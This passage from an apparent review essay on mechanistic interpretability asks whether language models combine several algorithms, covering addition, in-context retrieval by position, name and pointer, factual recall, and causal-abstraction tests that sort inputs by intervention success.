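Errors might help distinguish between the accounts if each predicted a different wrong answer. The table compares 36 + 59 = 95, which needs a carry in column addition, with 32 + 54 = 86, which does not.

| What goes wrong | Answer to 36 + 59 | Answer to 32 + 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition without the carry | 85 | 86 (no error) |
| Size estimate more than 5 too low | 85 | 76 |
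| Wrong last digit, right size | a nearby number, such as 94 | a nearby number, such as 85 |
| Weak signal on the circle of period 100 | 85 or 105 | 76 or 96 |
| Weak heuristics for the answer's range | 85 or 105 | 76 or 96 |

Calculating the scores for an ideal Clock makes the fourth row precise. If the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 contribute equally, the right answer scores 4. An answer that is off by 10 scores 3.81, because it has the same position as the right answer on the first three circles and a similar one on the last. An answer that is off by 1 scores only 1.12. Mistakes should therefore usually be off by 10.

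Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number for a sum, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Forgotten carries do not explain the low answers, which were no more common when the units digits added up to more than 10. GPT-J also tended to give smaller numbers higher logits, which may explain why more of its errors were low than high.

The errors are therefore evidence against column addition, but they do not distinguish between a poor size estimate, a weak long-period circle and weak range heuristics. This is expected if the three descriptions refer to the same mechanism.

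### Complementary parts and sufficient alternatives

Two components are *complementary parts* if each supplies something the answer needs that the other lacks. They are *sufficient alternatives* if each could find the answer alone. For example, two people adding numbers are complementary parts if one estimates the size of the sum while the other works out the last digit. If each does the whole sum and they compare results, they are sufficient alternatives, and only then are there two algorithms for the sum.

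Haiku's routes are complementary, because the size route cannot distinguish 95 from 94 and the last-digit route cannot distinguish 95 from 85. Their effects add in the logits, but they are parallel steps of one algorithm. They are not an additive mixture by the definition used here, because neither route is a candidate algorithm for the sum.

The interventions on Haiku are consistent with this, since disabling the last-digit route changed the last digit. But instead of just removing the features, the researchers set them to the negative of their normal values, which pushes the model away from the original answer. This could hide a weaker alternative route that would still have produced 95 if the features had been set to zero. Other components can also compensate when one is removed, so even a correct answer after a removal would need careful interpretation.

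A single route could still contain alternatives that are each enough to produce the right answer. A number's last digit follows from its remainders on division by 2 and by 5. For example, an odd multiple of 5 must end in 5. The circles of period 2 and 5 could therefore determine the last digit without the circle of period 10. If the circles have equal strengths, these two together give the right last digit a lead of 0.69 over the highest-scoring wrong one, compared with 0.19 for the circle of period 10 alone. Such overlap may help explain why removing one type of heuristic in Llama3-8B lowered accuracy by only 29 points.

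In a partial test, Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2. Some probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity, so the other periods do not fully replace these neurons. A more direct test would remove the period-10 neurons in one run and the period-2 and period-5 neurons in another. If the model still got the last digit right in both runs, it would have two sufficient ways to find it.

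Another example from Lindsey and colleagues is a better candidate for sufficient alternatives. Haiku has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while a shortcut goes more directly from Dallas to Austin. Either path could in principle give the whole answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered Sacramento, so the shortcut was too weak to keep the answer at Austin. To test whether the shortcut is sufficient alone, they would have to remove the Texas features without adding another state.

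## Retrieving names and facts: mechanisms whose contributions add up

After reading "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", a language model can find the name of the person who loves pie in several ways, each of which could give the whole answer by itself. Retrieval is therefore a more promising place to look for an additive mixture than Haiku's addition, where neither route was enough on its own. Earlier studies had concluded that models find the name by the pair's position in the list, but the evidence was good only for lists of two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used longer lists in *Mixing Mechanisms* and found two more mechanisms.

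### Three ways to find the answer

In the main example, the prompt has four clauses, which say that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, followed by a question about what Tim loves. With the *positional mechanism*, the model locates Tim in the fourth clause and retrieves the food from that clause. With the *lexical mechanism*, it searches for the food whose vector encodes the name Tim. With the *reflexive mechanism*, it follows a pointer directly to "tea".

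Some questions need the pointer because attention in these models only looks back at earlier tokens. "Tea" comes after "Tim", so the vector at "tea" can record the name, and a search for "Tim" will find that vector. If the question is "Who loves tea?", a search for "tea" cannot find Tim in the same way, because the vector at "Tim" cannot record a word that comes later. Instead, the "tea" in the list picks up a pointer to Tim, the "tea" in the question copies this pointer, and the last token of the prompt uses it to retrieve the name.

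### A swap that makes the three disagree

All three mechanisms produce "tea", so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with an interchange intervention. Their second prompt paired Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, in that order, and asked what Ann loves. They recorded the residual stream at the prompt's last token, just before the model retrieves the answer, and copied it into the same place in the first prompt. The copied vector should contain information for finding the answer, but not yet the answer.

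| Mechanism | What the copied vector carries | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second clause" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of them | nothing that matters | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the right answer to the second prompt, so the vector might contain the word itself rather than a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a second prompt whose answer was "cod", a word that does not occur in the first prompt. The model did not answer "cod". This is the expected result if the vector held a pointer, because the pointer would have nothing to point to. When they copied the vector from one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it could name a food absent from the first prompt.

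### How the balance changes with position and length

The main experiments tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 20 clauses. All nine models did two tasks, and two of the smaller ones did ten. One task described objects in boxes. The others had three items per clause, such as "John performed rock music on the piano".

The positional mechanism dominated when the copied vector pointed to the first or last clause. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma 2 2B, the model the researchers studied most closely. Many other answers came from clauses close to the indicated one, which suggests that the model represented the position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered most in these middle clauses. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer was the first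 item in its clause, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer was the last. Both contributed when the answer was in between.

The number of clauses had more effect than the length of the text. When the researchers padded shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of a 20-clause list, the results barely changed. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt.

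### Adding the three mechanisms

To predict the model's output after a swap, the researchers gave the candidate answer in each clause i the logit

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1(i = i_L) + w_ref · 1(i = i_R).

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P's position in the list. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each affect a single clause. Their weights can differ from clause to clause.

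To illustrate with made-up weights, suppose that in the swap above the positional mechanism adds 2 to the logit of the clause it points to and 1 to each neighbour, the lexical mechanism adds 2, and the reflexive mechanism adds 0.5.

| | ale | jam | pie | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Lexical | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflexive | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total logit | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
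| Probability | 61% | 22% | 14% | 3% |

"Ale" wins because it gets lexical support and some positional support that spreads from its neighbour. Without that spread, "ale" and "jam" would tie.

The logits of Gemma 2 2B showed a similar pattern. When the positional mechanism pointed to clause 6 and the reflexive one to clause 14, the logits had a broad hump around clause 6, a sharp spike at clause 14, and another spike wherever the lexical mechanism pointed. But the mechanisms also interacted in ways the formula ignores, so their contributions were not purely additive. The lexical spike grew and the hump shrank when the two were close together, and the lexical spike shrank when it was near the reflexive one.

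The formula still fits well. The researchers made 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, averaged the probabilities for each combination, and fitted the formula to 70% of these averages. The table shows how closely the formula agrees with held-out averages for Gemma 2 2B on the music task. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and the columns show the answer's position in its clause.

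| Formula | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Lexical only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
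| Same probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper contrasts the full formula's average of 0.95 with 0.44 for the older view, in which the model picks the exact clause by position. This exaggerates the difference, because the measure heavily penalises a formula that puts all its probability on one clause. Such a formula scores 0.44 even if the model gives that clause a probability of 0.24, nearly five times chance. The comparison seems to treat the lexical formula the same way, since that formula scores 0.12 but could have matched the last row with a weight of zero. The bell curve alone is a fairer comparison, and the full formula clearly beats it in all three columns.

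### Why disagreement is stronger evidence than fit

On an ordinary prompt, i_P, i_L and i_R all refer to the same clause. The right answer's logit is then the height of the bell curve plus w_lex plus w_ref, and any division of that total among the three terms would fit equally well. Asked what Tim loves, a model with the made-up weights would give "tea" a probability of 95% if it used all three mechanisms, 61% with only the positional mechanism, 71% with only the lexical one and 35% with only the reflexive one. "Tea" would be the top answer in every case. A good fit on such prompts would therefore be weak evidence about which mechanisms the model uses, just as a good fit to the Clock formula did not rule out the Pizza algorithm.

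The swap makes each mechanism point to a different clause, so their weights appear separately in the logits. It also produces answers that the competing accounts do not predict, such as "ale", which a model that used only position would not be expected to give.

A limitation of this design is that the copied vector puts the model in a state that consistent prompts may never produce, and the mechanisms might have different weights when they agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly checked this by making the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, and the model then consistently chose the clause that both indicated.

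A more serious limitation is that the formula describes averages over 150 prompts. As with the averages fitted to in-context learning, the good fit does not rule out that the network switches between mechanisms depending on the input. Even the width of the hump could come from averaging sharp peaks in slightly different places. Sorting the prompts by which mechanism explains each one would be a better test for switching.

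### Several keys for one lookup

The best evidence that the mechanisms add up on a single prompt comes from individual attention heads. A head decides how strongly to attend to an earlier token by multiplying a query vector from the current token with a key vector from the earlier one. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) searched these vectors for signals of position and of the paired word, using lists of nine objects in boxes. In heads of Llama 3.1 8B that attended to the right box, the signal for position usually took up two or three dimensions and the signal for the paired word nine or ten.

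To test these signals, they swapped parts of the right box's key with those of another box's key. Swapping either signal moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. A head's attention score is by construction the sum of a positional part, a lexical part and a remainder, but the swaps show that both signals influence the same head.

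These results make it harder to count the algorithms. The positional and lexical mechanisms use the same heads for the lookup but differ in what those heads match. One could call this a single lookup with a combined key, like looking for a coat by both its peg and its colour.

The removal test supports counting the lexical mechanism separately, because it can mostly retrieve the answer alone, at least for some questions. In one experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the queried word in the question from attending to any item in the list. The model could then probably no longer tell where in the list that word had appeared, but its accuracy was still 90%. The positional mechanism works less well alone and is reliable only near the ends of the list. When the copied vector referred to someone absent from the first prompt, the model relied on position instead, and its answers scattered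 around the indicated clause. This is closer to an additive mixture than anything found in Haiku's addition.

### Newer architectures rely less on position

*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) applied the same swaps to 22 models and found that the balance between mechanisms depends on how a model represents position. Rotary encoding lets attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. Thirteen of the models apply it the same way in every layer, and in all of them the positional mechanism explained more answers than either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism. The other nine, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, vary the encoding between layers or omit it from some, and in each of them the lexical or the reflexive mechanism explained the most answers. Of the answers that any of the three mechanisms explained, the positional mechanism accounted for 65% in Qwen 2.5 72B, the highest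 share, and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4, the lowest.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that another group had trained with identical settings apart from the attention design. On the boxes task, the positional mechanism explained 17.6% of answers in the standard design and 10.0% in a design whose long-range layers had no position encoding. The lexical mechanism's share rose from 56.6% to 68.6%, and a probe's accuracy at reading an item's place in the list fell from 95% to 83%.

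The count includes near misses among the unexplained answers, so a less precise positional signal could look like a weaker one. But the share of unexplained answers also fell in the second design, from 24.1% to 20.0%, so imprecision alone does not account for the shift.

The two designs also failed on different tasks. When a prompt contained four similar keys and asked for the value of one, the standard design was right 85% of the time and the other design 57%. When the task was to return every value stored under one key, the standard design scored 35% and the other 81%. The nonstandard design's results fit a mechanism that finds relevant words easily but has trouble telling similar ones apart.

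The latest models may work differently again. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes a task that seems to require recording several relationships on one token. The open models it examined struggled with it, but newer frontier models could do it.

### Facts stored in the weights

When a prompt does not contain the answer, the model has to retrieve it from its weights. *Summing Up the Facts* studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", and traced the answer to four kinds of component:

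- Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and raise associated words such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read from "is in the country of" and raise many countries, mostly regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers raise many answers of the requested kind.

"Italy" gets the highest logit because it is the word that all four kinds of component promote. Over 106 prompts, the four kinds supplied 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of the right answer's logit, excluding some components that lowered it. Removing any one kind's direct effect on the logits raised the loss on all eight reported relations, by 11% to 714%.

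The paper illustrates the principle with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5, so only multiples of 6 get a positive total. Neither circuit could solve the task alone, and most of the components for factual recall couldn't recall the fact alone either. Relation heads don't distinguish Italy from Spain, and subject heads may also support Rome. These are complementary parts, like Haiku's two routes, so the paper's "additive" mechanisms are mostly not an additive mixture as defined here.

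The division of labour was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, where one relation head picked out the right sport for each athlete because information about the athlete had already moved to the relation tokens. When the researchers blocked that movement, the head raised the scores of the same sports for every athlete.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) supports the additive picture with a study of date-dependent facts in four open-weight models. In one route, the model adjusts its representation of the subject to the year in question, and attention heads read the answer from that representation. In the other, the last token attends to the year directly, and MLP layers use it to promote the answer that fits. The contributions of the two routes add up, and most questions use both. The balance between them varies across questions in much the same way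 in all four models. Because both routes promote the answer for the right year, they are better candidates for sufficient alternatives than subject and relation heads are, but additivity does not show that either route would be enough alone.

### A stored fact against the prompt

Researchers can also make mechanisms disagree through the wording of the prompt alone. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can answer "Apple" by recalling the fact or "Google" by copying from the prompt. GPT-2 small chose the copied word in 96% of cases.

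The attention heads that most favoured the fact attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than raising that of "Apple". Two of them accounted for about 70% of the total opposition to the copied word. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to that word by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. When contributions add up, the answer can therefore depend on a component that only suppresses one candidate.

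In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results for GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found that the results depend heavily on the set-up. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. In GPT-2, rewording the end of the prompt as a question ("What company developed iPhone?") raised factual answers from 5% to 50% without any intervention. When they combined the question with the stronger attention, about a third of the answers were neither the fact nor the copied word, as one would expect if these heads suppress copying without helping recall.

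They also found a flaw in the prompts that affects how to interpret the disagreement. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of those products' names include the maker's name, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". A model could complete such a prompt correctly by copying from the product's name, so some of the apparent recall may have been a second kind of copying. A prompt on which the candidate mechanisms disagree can identify the one in use only if no other mechanism would give the same answer, which is why the test with "cod" was important.

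Later work has found similar conflicts elsewhere, but gives reason to doubt that particular heads have fixed roles. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that in models that process images and text, a small set of upper-layer heads settles conflicts between an image and stored knowledge. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research reporting that heads that favour the prompt and heads that favour memory can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

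## A fine-tuned GPT-2: different algorithms for different inputs

If a candidate algorithm correctly predicts the effects of only some interventions on a network, the network may use that algorithm for some inputs and a different one for others. An average over all inputs cannot show this, so two research teams have sorted inputs by whether interventions on them succeed. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied versions of GPT-2 small they had trained to add numbers and evaluate logical formulas. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a general procedure and tried it on three tasks. The inputs often fall into clear groups, but so far this is only weak evidence that the networks use separate algorithms.

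### An algorithm as a small causal model

Both studies rely on causal abstraction, which treats an algorithm and a network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. "Add X and Y first" is a causal model with inputs X, Y and Z, an intermediate variable P = X + Y, and the output P + Z. A network is a much larger causal model whose variables are its activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if each of the algorithm's variables matches some part of the activations, and changing that part affects the network's output just as changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

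Interchange interventions test how well the algorithm matches the network, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps whose result the algorithm predicts. Networks tend to spread a quantity over many neurons, so both groups found the activations to swap with distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It looks for a subspace, a limited set of directions in a layer's activations, and swaps only the part of the activations along those directions. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to bring the outputs after the swaps as close as possible to the algorithm's predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. The method allows only linear subspaces. This restriction matters because Sutter and colleagues later used unrestricted mappings to match an algorithm perfectly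 even to an untrained network.

### What a score of 70% can mean

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm with an interchange intervention accuracy of 70% is mostly right or completely misleading. At least three situations could produce this accuracy.

The hypothesis may be poor and the successes coincidental. A useful baseline is the score of a subspace that has no effect on the output. With numbers from 1 to 10, two random inputs have the same X + Y 6.7% of the time. The swap should then change nothing, so such a subspace would score 6.7% for "add X and Y first". A score of 70% is far above this, but when a variable is only true or false, coincidences are much more common, and a subspace with no effect can score 75%.

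The failures may also be noise. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers usually report such scores without a margin of error. By the paper's simplest formula, 1,000 random swaps give a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points either way. More swaps shrink the margin, but they do not remove failures caused by a slightly wrong subspace, which can occur for any input.

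Finally, the hypothesis may hold for only some inputs. If it holds for 84% of them, and a swap succeeds only when both inputs are in that group, the score is 0.84², or about 70%.

The pattern of failures can distinguish the last two situations, since noise spreads failures over all inputs while a partly valid hypothesis concentrates them on particular ones. Geiger and colleagues had already used this in 2021. They treated each input as a point in a graph, connected two inputs if swaps in both directions succeeded, and looked for the largest set in which every input was connected to every other. This standard is strict, because a single failed swap between two inputs keeps them out of the same set.

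### GPT-2 small adds three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10 until it answered all 1,000 correctly. They defined seven candidate models, each with one intermediate variable P. The table shows each model's prediction for 4 + 2 + 8 when P takes its value from 3 + 9 + 5.

| Candidate model | P | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| X not yet added | X | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
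| Y not yet added | Y | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Z not yet added | Z | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |
| X and Y first | X + Y | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Y and Z first | Y + Z | 4 + 14 = 18 |
| X and Z first | X + Z | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| All at once | X + Y + Z | 17 |

The researchers searched for a matching subspace for each candidate in each of the 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could easily find the three numbers separately, so the network had not begun to add. By layer 11, only the complete sum remained. In between, the scores changed gradually, and every candidate except "all at once" was only partly accurate. "X and Y first" scored higher than the other two orders, probably because GPT-2 cannot attend to later tokens, so it can use X when it processes Y but cannot yet use Z.

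"All at once" scored perfectly in every layer, but this is not evidence that the network adds all three numbers in one step. To score perfectly, the swap only has to carry over everything the network needs for its answer, and a subspace can hold that information before any addition happens. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call "all at once" the trivial model.

### Assigning each input to a model

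They then tested each candidate at layer 7 on every pair of inputs, in both directions. They gave each pair a weight of 1 if both swaps succeeded, 0.5 if one did, and 0 if neither did. A candidate's accuracy on a group of inputs is the average weight of the pairs within that group.

They divided the inputs among candidates with a greedy procedure, which takes the best available step each time without looking ahead. For each candidate, the procedure starts with the best-connected inputs and adds more as long as the group's accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. The candidate with the largest group keeps those inputs, and the procedure repeats with the rest. Any inputs that no candidate can explain go to the trivial model. The resulting combined causal model uses a different intermediate variable depending on the input.

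The quality of a combined model depends on its *faithfulness*, which is its interchange intervention accuracy, and its *strength*, which is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. These two measures trade off against each other. A combined model that assigns every input to the trivial model has perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Assigning every input to "X and Y first" instead gives full strength, but many swaps fail.

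When Pîslar and colleagues required a faithfulness of at least 0.9, the combinations covered more inputs than any of their members alone. This advantage disappeared when the threshold was 0.8.

This shows that no single candidate describes layer 7 for all inputs, but it doesn't show that the network uses several algorithms. One of the successful combinations joins "X not yet added" with "X and Y first". These could be two stages of one procedure that has added X and Y by layer 7 for some inputs but not others. Pîslar and colleagues describe the candidates as different points in a computation. One could check this by following the "X not yet added" inputs through the next few layers to see whether X + Y appears there.

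A mixture of "X and Y first" and "Y and Z first" would be a better example of switching by input. The paper describes a network that chooses between these orders based on the size of X, but only to illustrate the method. The combination of all candidates, which was strongest at high faithfulness, includes both orders, but the paper does not report which inputs were assigned to each.

The procedure also assigns each input to one candidate even if several fit it, so it cannot distinguish switching from an additive mixture. If layer 7 held both X + Y and Y + Z for the same input, and the network used both, the result would still look like switching.

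### Half the inputs for free

The second task was to evaluate formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". X and Y are each true or false, the connective is "and" or "or", and X, Y and the bracket may each have a "not" in front, which makes 64 possible inputs. The network could evaluate the bracket first and then apply the outer "not", or it could use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside, which turns the example into "X or not Y".

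In layer 10, single candidates explained at most about half of the inputs at full faithfulness. A combination of X with X′, the value of X after its own "not", explained 75%. The best combination the paper mentions explained 88%. It combined whether there is a "not" before X with the value of X after both its own "not" and the outer one, a value that only the De Morgan method computes.

Most of these figures are less impressive than they look, because subspaces that have no effect on the output can also score well. Suppose the subspace for X has no effect. When X is true for both inputs, swapping X should leave the output unchanged, and it does, so the swap counts as a success. The 32 inputs with X true, half of the total, therefore form a perfect group. An ineffective subspace for X′ would add half of the remaining inputs, for a total of 48 out of 64, or 75%. If each candidate may take only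 one group, only the 88% result is higher than two ineffective subspaces could achieve.

The same calculation explains why every candidate looked equally good at a faithfulness of 0.8. An ineffective subspace for X already scores 75% over all pairs, because the two inputs have the same X half the time, and in half of the other cases X doesn't affect the answer (for example, when Y is false in "X and Y").

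Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by accepting a group only if it contained at least one *impactful* pair, for which the swap should change the answer. A group in which X is always true contains no such pair. Pîslar and colleagues counted every pair, so their figures of 50% and 75% do not show that the network uses the variables in question.

### A clean split inside one algorithm

Li and colleagues turned the sorting of inputs into a procedure with four steps:

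1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a subspace that partly matches a variable of the hypothesis.
3. Connect the inputs for which swaps succeed in both directions, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and examine what it relies on.

Li and colleagues first tried their method on a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two of six tokens, such as whether the second and fourth are the same. The network was 99.7% accurate. They deliberately began with an overly simple hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. The search found a nearly perfect match at the end of the prompt and an earlier place with a score of about 0.78.

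In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the inputs split cleanly into two groups by whether "A and B" was true. Swaps within either group nearly always succeeded, but swaps between the groups often failed, as one would expect if the network used different algorithms for the two groups.

That part of the network actually holds C, which is only part of what determines the answer. When "A and B" is false in both inputs, the answer equals C, so swapping C also swaps the answer. When "A and B" is true in both, the answer is true whatever C is, so the swap cannot produce a wrong prediction. Only swaps between an input where "A and B" is true and one where it is false can show that information about A and B is missing. If A, B and C are each true half the time, a subspace that holds only C would score 0.81, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured. When they searched for C directly, they found it in the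 same place.

They then added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. This variable again matched almost perfectly in one place and partially in an earlier one, where the inputs split by whether A was true. They had now recovered the whole formula, starting from its output. They conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". The evidence for the first formula is good, but the searches they report did not look for "A or C", which the second would require.

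So a clean split can point to a missing variable in one algorithm rather than a second algorithm. Even a perfect score does not rule out a missing variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another, but the subspace consisted of smaller parts that represented the identity of each word.

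### Positions in a list and the languages of cities

The procedure gave a more promising result on the retrieval task of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms all contribute to the answer. Li and colleagues tested only the positional hypothesis, using Gemma 2 2B and lists of ten clauses such as "John fills a cup with beer". Just 24% of prompt pairs were connected. The prompts that this hypothesis explained well were mainly questions about the first three clauses or the last one, while the others were mainly about the middle clauses.

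A classifier that used only the clause's position selected a group in which 90% of swaps succeeded. A classifier that used features of the network's activations selected a group in which 98% succeeded, so the boundary depends on more than position.

Unlike the split in the logic task, this one probably does reflect a change in the balance between mechanisms. But the evidence comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who set up the mechanisms to give different answers and found answers that matched the lexical and reflexive ones. The split by itself shows where the positional hypothesis fails, and a positional signal that became too vague in the middle of the list would also produce that split.

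The third task was factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that holds the language spoken in a city, separately from the city's country, continent and other attributes. The subspace scored only 14.3% on new examples. The sorting produced one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98% accuracy. Swaps among the remaining cities mostly failed.

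Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace captures a few major languages but not language in general. Even that conclusion may be too strong. When both cities are English-speaking, the swap should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no effect would also pass. Such a subspace would produce one perfect group for each language, and the procedure would find the largest groups first. Testing only pairs for which the swap should change the answer, such as from English to Spanish, would show whether the subspace has any effect.

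### Tests for a second algorithm

Researchers can distinguish a missing variable from a second algorithm by adding the variable that separates the groups to the algorithm, then testing swaps between the groups. In the logic task, the enlarged algorithm predicts that swapping C gives "A and B" from one input combined with C from the other. If these predictions hold for all pairs of inputs, including pairs from different groups, one algorithm is enough.

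A second algorithm should have its own intermediate quantities. For example, if GPT-2 adds Y and Z first for some sums, swapping Y + Z should change the answers to those sums as predicted, and X + Y should not appear in any layer.

Another test is whether the circuit for one group also works on the other. Rai, Geva and Yao (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, 2026) applied this test to pairs of variants of the same task, such as questions about different positions in a list. They found a circuit for each variant separately and then ran it on the other. Across three models and 136 pairs, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 cases, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven.

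These seven pairs are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other. None of the seven pairs involved addition, but the researchers tested only five addition variants, all in one model.

Researchers have to search for a circuit on each group of inputs separately, because a single circuit for all of them can hide the difference. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using an equal mix of addition and list questions. Measured in logits, that circuit preserved 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the lists. The circuit they found using addition alone scored −17% on the lists, which is worse than having no circuit.

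Even circuits with the same components can work differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in a task where GPT-2 small has to name the recipient of a gift, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". The circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the recipient or the giver was named first. Both groups used the same attention head to copy the recipient's name, but the head received different signals. If the recipient was named second, earlier components marked the name as the second item in a pair. Otherwise, the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure.

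The model seems to switch algorithms depending on the input, at least in the early part of the circuit. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. The pattern also depends on the model, since the circuits in Pythia-160M grouped mainly by the wording of the prompt.

### How much a flexible partition can fit

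A method that can divide the inputs into groups can make almost any hypothesis look accurate. If every input has its own group, no swap can fail and the score is perfect. Coarser divisions have a milder form of this problem, because the greedy procedure measures accuracy only within groups. With two equal groups, it leaves half of all pairs untested, and with ten it leaves nine tenths untested. More candidates also give the procedure more chances to find a group that fits.

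When every swap within a group must succeed, chance alone is unlikely to produce a large group. If each swap among 1,000 inputs had an independent 70% chance of success, the largest group with no failures would contain only about 15 inputs. Large groups therefore reflect something systematic, but it may be uninformative, such as all the inputs having the same value of the variable.

The classifier that Li and colleagues train has to predict the results for new inputs, so it guards against groups that exist only in the sample, but not against uninformative ones. For the cities, a classifier predicted the group with 90% accuracy, which it could have done just by recognising the language.

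As a stricter check, Rai and colleagues automatically grouped prompts by which connections mattered for each one, found a circuit for each group, and compared these circuits with circuits from random groups. Neither of the original circuits had transferred in seven pairs. In four of these, the new circuits clearly divided the two variants between them, and in a fifth they did so less clearly. But circuits from random groups also showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the automatic groups were not consistently more distinct than random ones.

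## Testing a network for several algorithms: what the cases share and where the tests fail

Flexible partitions can make one algorithm look like several, and the other tests for a mixture can also mislead. The table lists the signs that each form of mixture should leave in a network, along with the clearest case of that form.

| | Additive mixture | Switching by input | Parallel copies | Change over training |
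|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Different patterns added on one input | One pattern per group of inputs, a blend only on average | One formula added at several settings | Shares of the patterns shift between checkpoints |
| Embeddings | No reliable sign | No reliable sign | One structure per copy, such as several circles | One structure grows as another fades |
| Circuits | Two routes to the output, perhaps through the same heads | A different circuit for each group | Similar circuits with different settings | One circuit early, another late |
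| Removing one algorithm | A smaller lead, but mostly right answers | Errors in one group only | A smaller lead, and errors where the other copies are weak | An effect that depends on the checkpoint |
| Clearest case | Lookup by position and by name in language models | First and later points in the time-series network | The main circles in Model A | From inference to retrieval in the Markov-chain networks |

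These cases are not equally strong. The two kinds of lookup share attention heads, and the time-series circuits come from one trained network.

### A procedure for testing candidates

The cases suggest six steps.

1. **Write down the candidates**, with the intermediate quantities that each would compute. Two candidates that predict the same quantities in the same places are one candidate.
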